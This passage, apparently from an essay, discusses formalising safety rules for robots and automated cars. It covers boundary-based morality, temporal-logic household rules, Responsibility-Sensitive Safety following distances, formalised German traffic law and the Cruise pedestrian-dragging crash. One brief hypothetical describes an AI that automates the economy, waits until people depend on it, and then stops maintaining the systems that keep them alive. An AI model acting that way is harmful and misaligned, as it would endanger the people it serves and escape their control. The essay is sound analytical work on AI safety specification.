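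In a comment on *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality*, he called the approach based on *boundaries* his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency". *Boundaries / Membranes* (Lakin, 2023) quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. Examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin and the fence around a family's yard. A rule that protects the skin and everything inside it would cover knives, boiling water and poisons without listing them. But food also enters the body, so the rule would have to distinguish the sandwich a guest asked for from the peanuts the guest didn't know about.

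One way to make boundaries exact uses *Markov blankets*. Let $I$ stand for the variables inside a person, $E$ for those outside and $B$ for those at the surface. $B$ is a Markov blanket if

$$P(I, E \mid B) = P(I \mid B)\,P(E \mid B).$$

Once you know the state of the surface, learning more about the kitchen gives you no further information about the inside of the person.

Abram Demski objected to this in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, with an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. In a physical model of the kitchen, each variable describes one place at one time, and a Markov blanket is a fixed selection of these variables. But a child moves in response to what she notices. If she smells biscuits, she will be beside the oven a minute later, and otherwise that space will contain air. No fixed selection of places and times encloses all of the child and nothing else in both cases.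 A model could have a variable for the child wherever she goes, but whoever built it would already have picked her out and wouldn't need the blanket to find her.

John Wentworth replied that the variables don't have to be tied to fixed places. "The temperature of the child's skin" is well defined even though the skin moves, and a Markov blanket could consist of such quantities. Demski accepted the point and qualified his title, but he still thought it would be hard to give these variables the causal properties that separate a person's inputs from her outputs. A robot needs that distinction because looking at someone's face and injecting her with a drug both involve interactions across her skin. According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, he knew of no existing framework that could make the distinction but saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist.

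A working definition would still need exceptions. In a dialogue with Chris Lakin, davidad pointed out that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from removing a tumour even if the patient had agreed, much as Asimov's First Law might. Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would let people consent to such crossings, but davidad said he did not see how to fill in the mathematical details.

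A person can also come to harm without any boundary being violated. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. On a smaller scale, a care robot could stop bringing water to someone who can't get out of bed. Lakin, who wrote the compilation, suggested that breaking an agreement to help is a kind of theft and so does violate a boundary. To apply that rule, a robot would need a record of who had promised what to whom. Lakin also expected that clean air and clean water would need their own rules. Boundaries might therefore shorten the list of hazards considerably, but they probably wouldn't reduce it to one.

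### What the robot can evaluate

In her talk *Using Formal Languages*, the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith says she expects people to communicate with computers mostly in natural language. She recommends formal languages for situations that demand precision, sound reasoning or verification.

One of her household rules is to make sure that bath water is between 38 and 43 °C immediately before someone gets in. In temporal logic this could be

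$$\Box\big(\bigcirc\,\mathit{enter} \rightarrow 38 \le T \le 43\big),$$

where *enter* is true at the step when someone gets into the bath. Another rule tells a robot how to help a person from a car to the pavement: open the nearest door, help the person stand, move them clear of the door, close it, and walk them across. A robot that earned half the reward for half the steps might learn to leave someone in the road. McIlraith and her colleagues therefore write the reward as an automaton that keeps track of which steps the robot has completed.

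A thermometer can settle whether the bath rule holds. Another of her rules, "do not vacuum while someone in the house is sleeping", depends on people behind closed doors. When information is missing, a designer can forbid whatever the robot cannot confirm to be safe. Suppose that four people live in the house and that, when a person is awake, the robot can confirm it 90% of the time. If these checks are independent, the robot may vacuum for only

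$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

of the time when everyone is awake. If it had to confirm ten more facts with the same reliability, the figure would drop to 23%. This reply saves the third premise at the expense of the fourth, because every uncertain fact enlarges $\hat{H}$ and leaves the robot less that it may do.

### How closely one car may follow another

Driving is a good test of the argument because cars' positions and speeds can be measured, traffic laws are written down, and accident records go back a long way. It also shows why absolute safety is too much to ask. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot guarantee that none of the cars around it will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, remark that forbidding this situation amounts to "staying in the parking lot". A home robot that had to rule out every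 possible accident would likewise have to stay switched off, which could itself harm someone who needed it to bring them water.

Mobileye's alternative is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a mathematical definition of "reasonable care". RSS requires that a car never cause an accident, provided that other road users behave within stated limits. It starts from five common-sense rules, such as "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken".

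They wanted a proof because test driving alone would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that an automated car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a safe following distance. Suppose the rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$ when the front car starts to brake at $b_f$, the hardest braking that the model allows for. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at $a$ during that time. In doing so it covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches the speed $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at $b_r$ or harder. With the usual braking distance of $v^2/2b$ for each car, the rear car avoids a collision if the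 initial gap is larger than

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ \ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

Comparing the stopping points is enough if $b_r$ is no greater than $b_f$. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap keeps shrinking. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

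Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, so it covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes. The front car stops in 25 m. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 m to stop, so the safe distance is 40.4 m. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs only 27.6 m, and the safe distance falls to 12.8 m.

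The last column of the table shows how many cars could use one lane if each were 5 m long, drove at 20 m/s and kept exactly the safe distance.

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 4,000 |
| 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 17.8 m | 3,200 |
| 4 m/s² | unlimited (stops instantly) | 65.4 m | 1,000 |

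RSS requires a car to respond as soon as the gap becomes unsafe, first by limiting its acceleration and then by braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than RSS assumes and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, and proved that no collisions occur.

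The proof is valid for both 40 m and 13 m. Choosing between them depends partly on facts about brakes and road surfaces, and partly on how rare a dangerous case must be before the rule may ignore it. Suppose regulators set both braking values at 8 m/s², but the car in front has better brakes and slows at 10 m/s². A car 12.8 m behind it that accelerates during its response time, as the rule permits, will hit it at nearly 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Raising the safe distance to 17.8 m prevents this crash but reduces the capacity of the lane by about a fifth. Setting the parameters therefore requires a value judgement, because the formula does not determine how many crashes to accept for how much traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade soundness against usefulness, and they want regulation to fix the values.

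RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls these notions "fundamentally social" because they refer to what a particular society accepts.

The need for a proof also influenced the rules. RSS does not require a car to speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. Under such a rule, a car between two others might have to accelerate for one and brake for the other, so engineers could no longer check each pair of cars separately.

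### Putting traffic law into temporal logic

RSS uses its designers' own definition of careful driving. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues instead tried to formalise existing law, working with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds., *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2023). They identified more than 160 rules relevant to motorways in the German road traffic regulations and formalised 111 of them in a language with operators for time; most of the others define terms.

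The rules contained more than 600 terms. The researchers treated half as things a car's sensors could observe, such as a vehicle, and tried to define the rest. Fewer than 60 terms were left without a complete definition, and about half of those were vague legal concepts, including "generally" and "to endanger". But a few vague terms can affect many rules, and only 62% of the formalised rules were complete.

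One incomplete rule requires drivers to "generally" leave enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front, even if it brakes suddenly. "Generally" allows for exceptions that nobody can list in full, so Westhofen and colleagues wrote one formula for cases that certainly satisfy the rule and another for cases that certainly violate it. In their simplified example, a vehicle certainly satisfies the rule if it keeps the distance or is in a convoy. It certainly violates the rule if it follows too closely outside a convoy at more than 10 m/s. A person has to judge the remaining cases, such as a car outside a convoy that follows too closely at 8 m/s.

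This is a good answer to the open texture of rules, because the mathematics marks the unclear cases without settling them. It also limits what "stated mathematically" can mean, because a robot still has to act in those cases. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes another approach, deontic logic, which can represent laws as obligations that drivers may sometimes break with justification, though someone still has to supply the justifications.

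When researchers replace a vague term with a number, they may choose different numbers. German law lets drivers pass on the right in dense traffic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found no legal value for traffic density and counted traffic as dense when at least eight other vehicles were within 20 m. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, required at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane travelling at 60 km/h or less, and let the overtaking car go up to 20 km/h faster. If cars in the left lane are 25 m apart and moving at 50 km/h, a car that passes them on the right at 60 km/h can satisfy Maierhofer's rule but break Esterle's.

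Courts sometimes put a number on a vague legal term. The law requires an overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster than the one it passes, and a court set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h, which Esterle and colleagues also used for cars. Formalisation can also expose contradictions. Esterle and colleagues found that one rule gives traffic on the main carriageway right of way, while another requires drivers to let merging cars in alternately where a lane ends, and the law doesn't make the second rule an exception to the first.

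Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only about 37% obeyed all the rules tested, and 63% kept the safe distance. Either most drivers broke the law during the few seconds they were recorded, or the formulas are stricter than the law as people apply it. An automated car that obeyed the formulas might drive differently from everyone else, but the researchers argue that its shorter reaction time would let it follow the rules without holding up traffic.

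### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard and steered right but still hit her. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), it stopped and then tried to pull over out of traffic, pulling her forward. It travelled about 20 feet (6 m) at 7.7 miles per hour, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

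*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that the car pulled over for safety, to reach a "Minimal Risk Condition". Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put based on the type of collision, including where on the car the impact occurred. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports the findings of an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent. The software had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, but then classified the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over.

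A formula against what happened next takes one line:

$$\Box(\mathit{personUnderneath} \rightarrow \mathit{still}),$$

where *still* means that the car does not move. It would not have helped. Fox Business reports that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout and that the system briefly detected her legs, but it never classified or tracked her. With *personUnderneath* false in the software, the car would have satisfied the formula while it dragged her. This was a failure of the third premise, in a company with a large fleet and a strong interest in getting it right.

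A cautious rule would demand less of perception. In Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have known that there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. In temporal logic, this could be

$$\Box\big(\mathit{halted} \rightarrow (\mathit{still}\ \,\mathcal{U}\ \mathit{checked})\big),$$

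where *halted* is true when the car comes to a stop after an impact, and *checked* becomes true when someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The taxi had registered an impact, so it could have followed this rule without recognising a person at all.

Under this rule, a driverless car would block the road after every minor scrape until someone had looked. Remote staff might do this quickly, since Koopman notes that Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known of the dragging almost immediately. But if the car stopped on a level crossing, the rule would keep it in the path of a train. An engineer could add an exception for level crossings, and another for a car that is on fire, but no test shows when the list of exceptions is complete.
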